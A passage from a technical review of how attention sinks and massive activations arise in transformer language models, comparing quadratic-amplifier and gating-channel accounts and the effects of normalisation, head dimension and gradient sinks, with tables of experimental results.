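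The evidence is thinner for delimiters than for the first position. Kiya and colleagues showed that a token forced to attend to itself becomes a sink, but they leave open whether sinks that arise naturally in mid-text form the same way. If they do, delimiters in Llama 2 7B would have to be exceptions to the rule that first-layer heads attend little to the current token. Massive activations in that model also appear only on the first period or newline. The second period in a text has the same embedding as the first and should attend to itself just as much, so something else must prevent massive activations on later delimiters.

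### Repeated tokens as a check

We can test the explanation without modifying the model by giving it a text that consists of one repeated token. Averaging identical value vectors returns the same vector, so every position leaves the first layer in the same state. The same holds for each later layer, so all positions should look like the first.

Gu and colleagues prove this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* for models that encode only relative positions or none at all. The result explains the sink rate of zero that they measured in Llama and Mistral on repeated tokens. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) likewise reports that every position behaves like a sink in Qwen3 4B, which rotates queries and keys, and in BLOOM, which adds a distance-dependent term to each attention score. GPT2-XL keeps its sink because it adds a different position vector to each embedding, so copies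 of a token are never identical.

Kiya and colleagues made the test more precise by inserting one different token. The table shows the sink rate for the first position in 64-token texts, where A is the repeated token and B is the different one.

| Text | Llama 2 7B, threshold 0.3 | Llama 2 7B, threshold 0.5 | Llama 3.2 3B, threshold 0.3 | Llama 3.2 3B, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A A … | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
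| B A A A A … | 77.5% | 61.5% | 77.4% | 64.6% |
| A B A A A … | 79.6% | 65.3% | 80.4% | 66.7% |
| A A B A A … | 68.3% | 8.4% | 68.8% | 1.8% |

A single B restores the sink because every average after it is a mixture. In the last row, the first two positions are still unmixed. In Llama 3.2 3B, both develop massive activations and share the attention, so the first seldom gets more than half. The explanation predicts this pattern quite precisely, and Qwen2 7B shows it too.

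The prediction does much worse in Mistral, where the rates at the lower threshold were 7 to 16%, and it nearly fails in Pythia 1B, where they stayed below 1%. Pythia's result is more puzzling because its first position has a sink rate of 73% in ordinary text without a BOS token. Dilution may be part of the explanation. As the number of copies grows, one B has less effect on the average, and the later copies may look like first tokens again. With B in front, Pythia's rate was 62% in a text of 16 tokens but 9% in one of 32. Kiya and colleagues treat mixing as either present or absent, and they acknowledge that a measure of degree is still missing.

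Yona and colleagues prove that in any such model, enough copies of a token dilute the effect of the text before them. As the number of copies after a fixed opening grows, the state of the last copy approaches the state the token would have alone, because the scores have an upper limit and the opening's share of the attention shrinks to zero. In Llama 2 7B, they saw the first attention layer's output approach its value for the token alone within 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla", even after a BOS token and a short prefix. When they switched off the few neurons that amplify the first token, the vectors of both the BOS token and the repeated tokens shrank, which is good evidence that the same mechanism amplifies both.

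Inducing a sink with repeated tokens can take many copies, and the number depends on the model. Yona and colleagues needed about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B Instruct and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Such large numbers are not surprising if heads score the BOS token higher than the copies. For example, if a head scores it 5 points higher than each copy, the BOS token still has 60% of the attention after 100 copies, 13% after 1,000 and 4% after 4,000.

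In Llama 2 7B, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" produced no sink. Nearly every item in that model's vocabulary becomes a spike token at the first position, so the theorem implies that these words should also become sinks after enough repetitions. But the theorem gives no bound on how many repetitions are needed, and Yona and colleagues suspect that other factors are involved.

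## How do massive activations arise?

By the second layer of Llama 2 7B, attention has made the first token's state moderately different from those of other tokens. The feed-forward layer that follows, called the spike layer, makes this difference enormous.

The layer's formula shows how this is possible if we write it as a sum over neurons. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that belong to neuron $i$, and let $w_{ki}$ be the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ through which the neuron writes to channel $k$. For a rescaled input $x$, the output in channel $k$ is

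$$y_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\;\text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x).$$

The input $x$ enters each term twice, through $g_i \cdot x$ and $u_i \cdot x$. If both products are 1 for an ordinary token, the neuron's activation is SiLU(1) × 1, or about 0.73. If both are 10 for the first token, the activation is about 100, so an input ten times as large produces an activation about 137 times as large. If $g_i \cdot x$ is −10 instead, SiLU returns almost zero and the neuron writes almost nothing.

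### The quadratic-amplifier account

Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared the vectors that enter and leave SiLU in Llama 2 7B, using 1,024 sentences. For spike tokens in the spike layer, SiLU hardly changed the vector's direction or length. If we therefore treat it as the identity, the output becomes

$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^{\top} U_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^{\top}.$$

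Each output channel has its own matrix $U_k$. Only the symmetric part, $S_k = \tfrac12 (U_k + U_k^{\top})$, affects the result, and a symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular unit vectors $s_m$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$:

$$x^{\top} S_k\, x = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m \cdot x)^2 .$$

In the spike channels, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, so we can drop all terms but one. RMSNorm gives $x$ the length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. The remaining vector $s$ has length 1, so $s \cdot x = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The output is therefore

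$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta .$$

(The paper gives the last expression as $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which leaves out the square.)

Llama 2 7B has a width of 4,096. If the first token's input were at 45 degrees to $s$, an eigenvalue of 1.25 would produce an output of 2,560, close to the model's largest massive activation. For an input in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the same eigenvalue would produce an average output of only 1.25.

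The formula explains most of the regularities of massive activations. Few channels are affected because few have a large $U_k$. The affected channels have nearly the same $s$, so they spike together, and the ratio between two of them is the ratio of their eigenvalues. In Llama 2 7B, the eigenvalues of the two massive channels should therefore have opposite signs and magnitudes in a ratio of about 1.7. Weaker alignment with $s$ would explain why the second spike token has smaller values. Its largest value is 31% of the first token's, which corresponds to a cosine 55% as large.

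The large eigenvalues come from a small number of neurons. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that these neurons have unusually large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$, and that their $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in nearly the same direction. If both point exactly along $s$, the neuron's contribution to channel $k$ is

$$w_{ki}\,\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert\,(s\cdot x)^2,$$

which is the quadratic form above with a single eigenvalue.

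Li and colleagues traced one of these neurons, number 7890, in Llama 2 7B. Its gate and up vectors are exceptionally long, and only the first token both aligned well with the gate vector and produced a large product with the up vector. Most of the neuron's output weights are near zero, but one of the few large ones leads to channel 2533, one of the model's two massive channels. Researchers who compress models had already singled out this weight. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) describes it as a super weight, a single number whose removal can make a model's predictions worse by orders of magnitude. The paper's compression experiments suggest that restoring this weight is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the large activations.

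### The gating-channel account

The quadratic form depends on SiLU acting as the identity. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in six models and judged it approximately true only in Llama 2 7B. They propose that one channel of the spike layer's input controls whether massive activations appear.

Their main example is Llama 3.2 1B, whose residual stream has 2,048 channels. They fed it sequences of five random tokens without a BOS token and recorded the input to the feed-forward layer of layer 2. In one sequence, the first token, the Czech word "stejně", had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and absolute values below 2 in all other channels. In channel 894, the four later tokens had values of 0.8, −0.8, 0.3 and 1.0. After the feed-forward layer, only the first token had massive activations, which can reach about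 400 in this model.

To see what one large input value does, let $z$ be the value in channel $c$ and keep all other channels fixed. The two inputs to neuron $j$ are

$$g_{jc}\,z + b_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_{jc}\,z + b'_j ,$$

where $b_j$ and $b'_j$ collect the contributions of the other channels. As $z$ grows, these constants matter less and less. SiLU passes the first expression on if $g_{jc}$ is positive and blocks it if $g_{jc}$ is negative. The output therefore approaches

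$$y \approx z^2 \sum_{j:\; g_{jc} > 0} g_{jc}\,u_{jc}\,w_j ,$$

where $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, the list of weights with which neuron $j$ writes to all channels. For a large negative $z$, the neurons with negative $g_{jc}$ are the ones that count.

This limit depends only on the weights, so Mao and colleagues could calculate the size of each neuron's term for all 2,048 input channels without running the model. For channel 894, neuron 1417 alone accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared sizes. The sum is less concentrated for every other input channel. Neuron 1417's column is concentrated on a few output channels, so the layer's output is too, as in massive activations.

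An output of 400 for an input of 8.8 corresponds to about $5.2\,z^2$, so an input of 1.0 would produce only about 5. The formula isn't reliable for such small inputs, because the constants then matter, but squaring can turn a roughly ninefold difference between tokens into a roughly eightyfold one.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether channel 894 has this effect on its own. They drew random values for all input channels from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large, and gave each a random sign. They then swapped the largest value into channel 894 and fed the result to the spike layer. Massive activations appeared, although the input was meaningless. As a control, they moved the largest of the same random values to channel 0 or channel 1742 instead. No massive activations appeared, so the response depends on which channel holds the largest value. Using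 distributions with more extreme values raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400.

They found a comparable channel in the other five models. The table also gives the results of their SiLU test, in which a perfect identity function would score 1 on both measures.

| Model | Spike layer | Gating channel | Sign that triggers | Main neurons | Cosine, before and after SiLU | Length after / before |
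|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 2 | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Neuron 7890 of Llama 2 7B appears here too, although Mao and colleagues found it by a different method from Li and colleagues.

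The evidence for a single channel is weaker in some of these models. Mao and colleagues chose the channel with the largest average difference between the first and second tokens as the gating channel. In QwQ-32B, several of the channels with the largest differences already carried massive activations, so the team excluded those and took the next one. They acknowledge that explaining a few models may require several channels. They also leave out mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks called experts. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work traced massive activations in such models to particular "super experts".

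### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

Both accounts describe an early feed-forward layer whose output grows with the square of its input and passes through a few neurons to a few channels. They would be almost the same if the direction $s$ lay mostly along one input channel. The product $s \cdot x$ would then be close to the value $z$ in that channel, and $\lambda_k (s\cdot x)^2$ would be close to a constant times $z^2$. One could check this in Llama 2 7B by measuring how much of $s$ lies in channel 310.

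The objection about SiLU is strongest for the two Qwen models, where the cosine is 0.30 or lower. DeepSeek-R1 8B scores only slightly below Llama 2 7B, so the claim that one model in six passes depends on the threshold chosen. Shangwen Sun and colleagues derived their account for Llama 2 7B and noted that other models differ in detail.

A low score does not necessarily rule out a quadratic output, because the test covers all neurons while massive activations come from very few. Suppose one neuron has a value of 20 before SiLU and 8,191 others have −5. SiLU leaves the 20 unchanged and shrinks the others to −0.03. The cosine between the full vectors before and after SiLU is only 0.19, even though the neuron that produces the massive activation keeps its value. The sum over all neurons in $U_k$ would be wrong in this case, but a sum over only the neurons with open gates would still be quadratic.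 Mao and colleagues' limit is a sum of this kind.

Their account also better explains why the sign of the input matters. Reversing $x$ in the real layer closes any open gate, but the quadratic form squares away the sign, so it gives the same output for a token aligned with $s$ and one that points the opposite way. Shangwen Sun and colleagues use the quadratic approximation only for spike tokens, so this does not contradict their results.

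One of Mao and colleagues' own experiments is hard to explain by a single channel. On ten sentences, they overwrote the first token's value in channel 894 just before the spike layer and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. With the original value of 8.8, it received 89% on average. The share stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5, then fell to about 46% at −7.5 and below. Later tokens have values around 0 or 1 in this channel and do not become spike tokens, so if the channel alone determined which tokens do, setting the first token's value to 0 should have made it behave like them.

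The constants $b_j$ and $b'_j$ may explain this. At $z = 0$, the neuron's two inputs reduce to these constants, and the first token's other channels may be enough to keep the gate open. A sufficiently negative $z$ would then outweigh those channels and close the gate. If so, channel 894 contributes a large part of a direction that also involves other channels, which is closer to the quadratic-amplifier account. Mao and colleagues describe the massive activations only at +25, where they are present, and at −25, where they are absent, so it is also possible that the activations shrank considerably in between without affecting attention.

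### The part played by normalisation weights

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the RMSNorm before the feed-forward layer. RMSNorm multiplies each channel by a learned weight, which can make one token's vector longer than another's, as it does for periods and newlines.

In Qwen3 4B, massive activations first appear in layer 7. In earlier layers, RMSNorm produces vectors of similar length for the first token and the rest. In layer 7, the first token's vector is much longer, and a larger share of its squared length comes from the channels with the largest weights. The feed-forward layer then amplifies it. After each of the feed-forward layer's three matrices, the difference in concentration between the first token's vector and the other tokens' vectors is also largest in layer 7.

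Suppose two tokens enter RMSNorm with the same overall length, but one has a value of 2 and the other a value of 1 in a channel with a weight of 4. They leave with 8 and 4 in that channel. If a neuron responds mainly to this channel, squaring makes its output for the first token four times its output for the second. The weight of 4 makes both outputs 16 times as large as a weight of 1 would.

These findings are compatible with both earlier accounts. Shangwen Sun and colleagues fold the normalisation weights into $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, so $s$ and $\lambda_k$ already include them. Mao and colleagues measured the input after RMSNorm had applied these weights, so a large weight may account for part of the 8.8 in channel 894.

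Shi and colleagues removed the RMSNorm and the feed-forward layer from layer 7, one at a time, to separate their effects. Without the RMSNorm, massive activations still appeared and persisted but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward layer, large values still arose in the middle of the network, then faded. They conclude that the feed-forward layer mainly generates the massive activations and the RMSNorm sets their scale. This is reasonable, but removing the RMSNorm removes both its learned weights and its rescaling to a standard length, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the weights.

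Shi and colleagues find the spike layer at the same depth as Shangwen Sun and colleagues do in Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The two studies differ on Llama 3.1 8B, where Shi and colleagues report layer 6, and layer 7 for the version trained to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues located the amplification in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and Mao and colleagues also found the spike in layer 2 of DeepSeek-R1 8B, which is derived from that model. The choice of criterion may partly explain the difference, since Shi and colleagues observe that the length of the first token's vector keeps growing after their chosen layer in Llama 3.1.

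### How the values persist and disappear

The residual stream is a running sum, so once the spike layer has written a massive activation, no later layer has to maintain it. In Llama 2 7B, layers 3 to 30 make 56 additions to the stream. If each addition had a random sign and a magnitude of about 26, a hundredth of the largest massive activation, together they would typically change that activation by about 190, or 7%. If each were a thousandth, the change would typically be below 1%.

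*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested the role of addition by removing the residual connections, so that each layer's output replaced the residual stream instead of adding to it. Massive activations still arose in early layers, but they largely stopped propagating. This supports the view that one layer writes the values and the stream carries them.

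In the Qwen3 4B experiment, Shi and colleagues say the values fade because, without the feed-forward layer in layer 7, the network has nothing to keep amplifying or maintaining them. But a value in an additive stream cannot fade unless some layer subtracts from it, so other layers must have cancelled the values, perhaps because their inputs had changed.

In the intact models, cancellation happens near the end. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the matrices $U_k$ for the spike channels of Llama 2 7B are unusually large only in the spike layer and the late feed-forward layer that removes the massive activations. SiLU also acts almost as the identity in both layers. The late layer can therefore use the same quadratic mechanism with the opposite sign. The spike token's rescaled state is nearly the same for every text, so almost the same correction works each time.

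Attention layers can also contribute to the cancellation. In Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B, a feed-forward layer and the attention layer after it produce the cancellation together, while in Qwen3 14B the last attention layer produces it alone. At the first position, attention is a fixed linear map, so a nearly constant input gives a nearly constant output that can provide the cancellation.

A model probably needs to remove the massive activations because it also has to predict the next token at the first position. If they remained, the final RMSNorm would shrink all other channels almost to zero, and the prediction for the second token would hardly depend on the first.

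Shi and colleagues report that massive activations appear again at the first token in the last two layers of the models they studied, but do not explain why. They measured mainly the lengths of vectors, which have no sign. In a plot of a late layer's output, a large value that cancels an existing massive activation would therefore look the same as a new one, and they may have observed such a cancellation.

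### Is a gated feed-forward layer necessary?

To test whether massive activations require the gated feed-forward layers described so far, Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained further versions of their 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, changing only those layers. One version used the older two-layer design with GeLU, a smooth function similar to SiLU, and no separate gate. Another used a single linear layer. The last replaced all feed-forward layers with more attention layers. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, measures how well each model predicts text, and lower is better.

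| Feed-forward design | Largest activation | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, with SiLU (SwiGLU) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Two layers, with GeLU | 3,369 | 69.3% | 10.1 |
| One linear layer | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |
| Attention only | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |

Large activations developed in all four models, so they require neither a gate nor a feed-forward layer. The GeLU result also shows that a model can reach values in the thousands without multiplying two projections of its input. Mingjie Sun and colleagues likewise found massive activations in GPT-2, which has GeLU layers.

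The design does affect how the values grow. With SwiGLU or GeLU, most of the growth happens in a single step, while the linear and attention-only models build up their smaller values over several layers. In a linear layer, the output in one channel is the dot product of a weight vector and an input of length $\sqrt{d}$. At a width of 4,096, a weight vector of length 1 can produce at most 64, so it would take about 11 such additions to reach 688. A quadratic form with an eigenvalue of 1 can produce 4,096 at once from the same input.

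The difference between 3,818 and 3,369 is too small to interpret, because other training choices change the largest activation much more. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained the gated model on twice as many tokens, its largest activation fell to 1,848. When they turned off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, it rose to 12,275. The gap between the two designs compared here and the other two is more informative, because the values also build up in a visibly different way. But the linear model also predicts text much worse than the rest, so part of its lower value may reflect poorer training overall.

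## How does the marked token come to draw attention?

After the spike layer, a few channels of the first token hold values in the hundreds or thousands. RMSNorm rescales the vector before it reaches any attention head, so the heads never receive values that large. Massive activations can therefore affect attention only through how this rescaling changes the whole vector.

### What RMSNorm does to a spike token

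Take a residual stream with 4,096 channels, the width of Llama 2 7B, and a token with a value of 2,000 in one channel, 1,000 in another and 1 in each of the remaining 4,094. The length of this vector is

$$\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{2000^2 + 1000^2 + 4094} \approx 2237.$$

RMSNorm multiplies every channel by $\sqrt{4096}/2237$, or about 0.0286. The two large values become 57.2 and 28.6, and each 1 becomes 0.03. A token with a value of 1 in every channel would pass through unchanged, so the spike token's content reaches the attention layer about 35 times weaker than an ordinary token's. Shangwen Sun and colleagues prove that no value can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 here, after this step, however large it was before.

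The rescaling also makes spike tokens look alike. Suppose two tokens have the same two spikes, but the signs of their other values are random. Without the spikes, the cosine between the two vectors would be close to 0. With them, it is 0.999. Even the size of the spikes hardly matters, provided that their ratio stays the same:

| Spikes before RMSNorm | Spikes after | Other channels after |
|---|---|---|
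| 667 and 333 | 57.0 and 28.5 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 57.2 and 28.6 | 0.03 |
| 6,000 and 3,000 | 57.2 and 28.6 | 0.01 |

This is why the first period in Llama 2 7B can act like the first token, although its massive activations are less than a third as large.

Measurements in that model match the arithmetic. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that spike tokens point in different directions before the spike layer and in nearly the same direction after it, with cosines close to 1. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that normalisation in layer 3 turns both the first token and the first period into a sparse vector with two distinct non-zero values.

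### From a constant vector to a high score

A head computes a token's key by multiplying the rescaled vector by $W_K$, which amounts to adding up the columns of $W_K$, each weighted by one channel. For the spike token in the example, two columns dominate:

$$k_1 \approx 57.2\,w_a + 28.6\,w_b,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the columns for the two spike channels. If all columns had length 1 and pointed in unrelated directions, these two would contribute a length of about 64, and the other 4,094 together would contribute less than 2. The key therefore barely depends on which token it came from. Shangwen Sun and colleagues report that the keys of spike tokens typically occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's space, which has 128 in Llama 2 7B. Llama then rotates each key by its position, but the first token's position never changes, so its rotated key stays constant too.

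With a fixed key $k^*$, the first token's score depends only on the current token's query:

$$s_{t1} \approx \frac{q_t \cdot k^*}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

A head becomes a sink head if most tokens' queries align better with $k^*$ than with other tokens' keys. Shangwen Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the queries and keys of two heads. In the sink head, the spike tokens' keys lie closer to the queries than other keys do, while in the other head both kinds of keys are about equally far from the queries. The map is only an illustration, because t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully.

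*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* provides better evidence from measurements of Llama 3 8B. The first token's residual stream vector is far longer than those of other tokens, but its keys are much shorter. Its score is high because of the angle between its key and the query. For example, suppose a query has length 20, ordinary keys have length 10 and a cosine of 0.05 with the query, and the first token's key has length 5 and a cosine of 0.8. In a head with 128 dimensions, ordinary tokens score 0.9 and the first token scores 7.1. With 99 ordinary tokens in the context, the first token would receive 83% of the attention.

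The marked token's score needs to be high only relative to the other scores, because softmax depends on the differences between them. A score of 0.9 against −5.3 would produce the same 83%. In Llama 2 7B, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that average scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while those for spike tokens were slightly positive.

### Do sinks in trained models depend on massive activations?

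Mingjie Sun and colleagues concluded in 2024 that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on the tokens that carry them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* tested this by intervention. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only what the first feed-forward layer adds to the BOS token. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the sink rate, normally 85 to 100% in the affected layers, was zero in every layer. They report similar results for Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, where they ablated several feed-forward layers.

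The experiment shows that these sinks depend on the output of early feed-forward layers at the BOS token, but it is less clear whether they depend on the size of the activations. In the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues located the amplification in the second layer and saw signs that the first feed-forward layer already helps to distinguish the first token. Removing that layer's output may therefore erase the mark as well as the later spike. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, object more generally that such interventions often change a vector's direction as well as its length.

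RMSNorm discards a vector's length, so dividing every channel of the spike token's vector by 100 would not change the next attention layer's input. The large size matters in later layers, because what they add to the stream then changes its direction less. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 64 at a right angle to the stream. A stream of length 2,237 turns by less than 2 degrees, while one of length 64 turns by 45 degrees. A massive activation can therefore keep the key nearly constant over dozens of layers.

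Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tried a gentler intervention, limiting the BOS token's values in Pythia 410M to a chosen range. Sinks generally weakened as the range shrank, but not steadily. They acknowledge that in some models sinks persisted after an ablation removed other effects of the massive activations.

### Changing the normalisation

Ablating a trained model cannot show whether a sink would have formed another way during training. To test this, Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. They counted a head towards the sink rate if any position in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

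| Normalisation | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

Sandwich normalisation keeps the RMSNorm before each layer and adds another to the layer's output before it enters the residual stream. Ignoring learned scales, no single addition can then exceed 64 in any channel, so reaching 520 would take at least nine additions. The largest activation fell by 86%, but the sink rate hardly changed.

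The query-key variant normalises only the queries and keys on the input side, instead of the whole input to the layer. Shangwen Sun and colleagues say the further drop to 92 confirms that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. The result is compatible with that view, but in this design large activations would also reach the value vectors without being rescaled, which could be a separate reason why training keeps them small.

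Neither sandwich model shows that a sink can form without a few dominant channels. RMSNorm's output depends on how large the spikes are relative to the other channels, and the table gives only their absolute size. If the spikes in the worked example were 520 and 260 instead of 2,000 and 1,000, with all other values still at 1, they would account for 99% of the vector's squared length. Spikes of 92 and 46 would account for 72%.

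Replacing RMSNorm with DynamicTanh provides a cleaner test. DynamicTanh squeezes each channel separately, essentially applying $\tanh(\alpha x)$ with a learned $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a value of 1 becomes 0.46 whether another channel holds 2 or 2,000. A spike therefore cannot suppress the rest of the token's content, so massive activations can no longer produce a sparse, constant vector this way. The model still developed the highest sink rate of the four, and its attention concentrated on the first token. Shangwen Sun and colleagues attribute this to alternative strategies but do not identify them.

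*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small pilot that changed the residual stream instead, replacing the plain running sum over layers with Block Attention Residuals. The average largest activation fell from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention on the sink rose from 0.183 to 0.202. Both activation values are below the usual threshold of 100 for massive activations, so the pilot only weakly supports the separation seen in the 7-billion-parameter models.

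### Larger spikes do not mean more sinks

Changes to the optimiser also moved the two measures apart. The table shows a selection of the runs by Shangwen Sun and colleagues, all with pre-norm:

| Training change | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 18.6% | 1,447 | 11.8 |
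| Learning rate not lowered over time | 56.8% | 2,870 | 10.7 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 63.3% | 1,848 | 9.5 |

Without weight decay, the largest activation more than tripled, but the sink rate fell by 12 points. The larger activation did not produce more sinks because, once a few channels dominate the vector, tripling them leaves the output of RMSNorm almost unchanged.

It does not explain why the sink rate fell. Gu and colleagues saw a similar effect in models with 60 million parameters, where the sink rate rose from 15.2% without weight decay to 18.2% at 0.1 and 41.1% at 0.5. Very strong weight decay nearly eliminated the sinks, but it also ruined the model. The effect of weight decay on the spikes themselves is less settled. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes their growth to weight decay, but in the 7-billion-parameter runs they were largest without it.

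Shangwen Sun and colleagues suggest that the sink rate is a good indicator of how well optimisation has gone. They list the constant learning rate among the favourable settings because it raised the sink rate, but their table shows that the resulting model predicted text worse than the baseline. In the 60-million-parameter models, too, the validation loss rose from 3.72 to 3.80 as weight decay went from 0 to 0.5 and the sink rate more than doubled.

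### Room for a separate key

If sinks depend on keeping one key apart from all others, they should be difficult to form in a head with few dimensions. Two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.35 in 8 dimensions, compared with 0.09 in 128. In a small head, a query that points towards the sink key will therefore also match many ordinary keys by chance.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues varied the head dimension in two ways. In one series, every layer had 32 heads, so shrinking the heads also reduced total attention capacity. In the other, they added heads as the head dimension shrank, to keep the product of head dimension and number of heads at 4,096.

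| Head dimension | Sink rate, 32 heads | Perplexity, 32 heads | Sink rate, fixed capacity | Perplexity, fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 10.5 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 10.3 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 256 | – | – | 52.1% | 10.1 |

The sink rate rises steeply in the first series, but the models with small heads are also much worse at predicting text, and weaker models might have fewer sinks whatever their head size. The second series is partial evidence against this explanation, because perplexity varies less and the sink rate still climbs from 11.0% to 52.1%.

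Very small heads seem to hinder sinks beyond their effect on model quality. At a perplexity of 10.7, the fixed-capacity model with 8-dimensional heads had a sink rate of 11.0%. Three models with 128-dimensional heads reached the same perplexity because of poorer optimiser settings, but their sink rates were 20.9%, 31.8% and 56.8%. At a perplexity of 10.3, however, 128 heads of dimension 32 gave a rate of 41.1%, and 16 heads of dimension 128 gave 41.7%. Above about 32 dimensions, most of the apparent effect of head dimension could therefore come from differences in quality or total capacity.

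These runs do not separate sinks from massive activations, because in the series with 32 heads the largest activation also rose, from 291 at dimension 8 to 3,818 at dimension 128.

### Could sinks cause massive activations?

Chen and colleagues argue that part of the causation runs in the other direction, through training. A gradient measures how the loss would change with a small change in some number, and the optimiser uses it to adjust the weights. When later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients flow back to its value vector with the same attention weights:

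$$\nabla_{v_1}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge 1} \alpha_{t1}\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for position $t$. Suppose 2,047 later tokens each give the first token 60% of their attention. Its value vector then collects gradients with a total weight of more than 1,200, while the average for other tokens is about 0.4. The difference is smaller in practice because gradients from different positions partly cancel. In the models that Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient at the input to an attention layer was typically 10 to 100 times as large for the first token as the average for the next 31. They call this a gradient sink.

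RMSNorm weakens a gradient on its way back to the residual stream, roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the token's vector. In the worked example, the spike token's gradient shrinks by a factor of about 35 compared with that of a token whose values are all 1. On this account, massive activations develop because they keep the concentrated gradient from disturbing earlier layers.

To test the idea, Chen and colleagues trained models with a modification called V-scale, which gives the gradient another place to shrink. It replaces each value vector $v$ by

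$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\; v,$$

where $C$ is a learned constant for each head. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale shortens them further and weakens the gradients that pass through them. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token fell from about 40 times the average for nearby tokens to 5.6 times. Its residual vector became much shorter, but the sinks remained about as strong. A model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in its activations and sinks.

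V-scale also changes the heads' outputs, which could itself have reduced the massive activations. At the smaller size, Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control model in which only the gradients changed. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount and substantial sinks remained. This is good evidence that gradients concentrated by sinks help produce massive activations during training, at least in small models similar to Llama. Chen and colleagues do not rule out other influences, such as the data or the optimiser.

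*Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the conference version of the study by Shangwen Sun and colleagues, identifies pre-norm as the key choice that enables massive activations and attention sinks to occur together. The V-scale models also use pre-norm, so their result shows that pre-norm allows massive activations to accompany sinks but does not make massive activations inevitable.

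### Separate effects on mixing

According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026), sinks limit how much attention mixes information among ordinary tokens, and massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink.

The first effect follows from the softmax. If a token gives 90% of its attention to the sink, only 10% remains for other tokens. RMSNorm could explain the second. It shrinks the sink token's own content almost to nothing before a head can copy it, and anything attention adds to the token's very long residual vector hardly changes that vector's direction.

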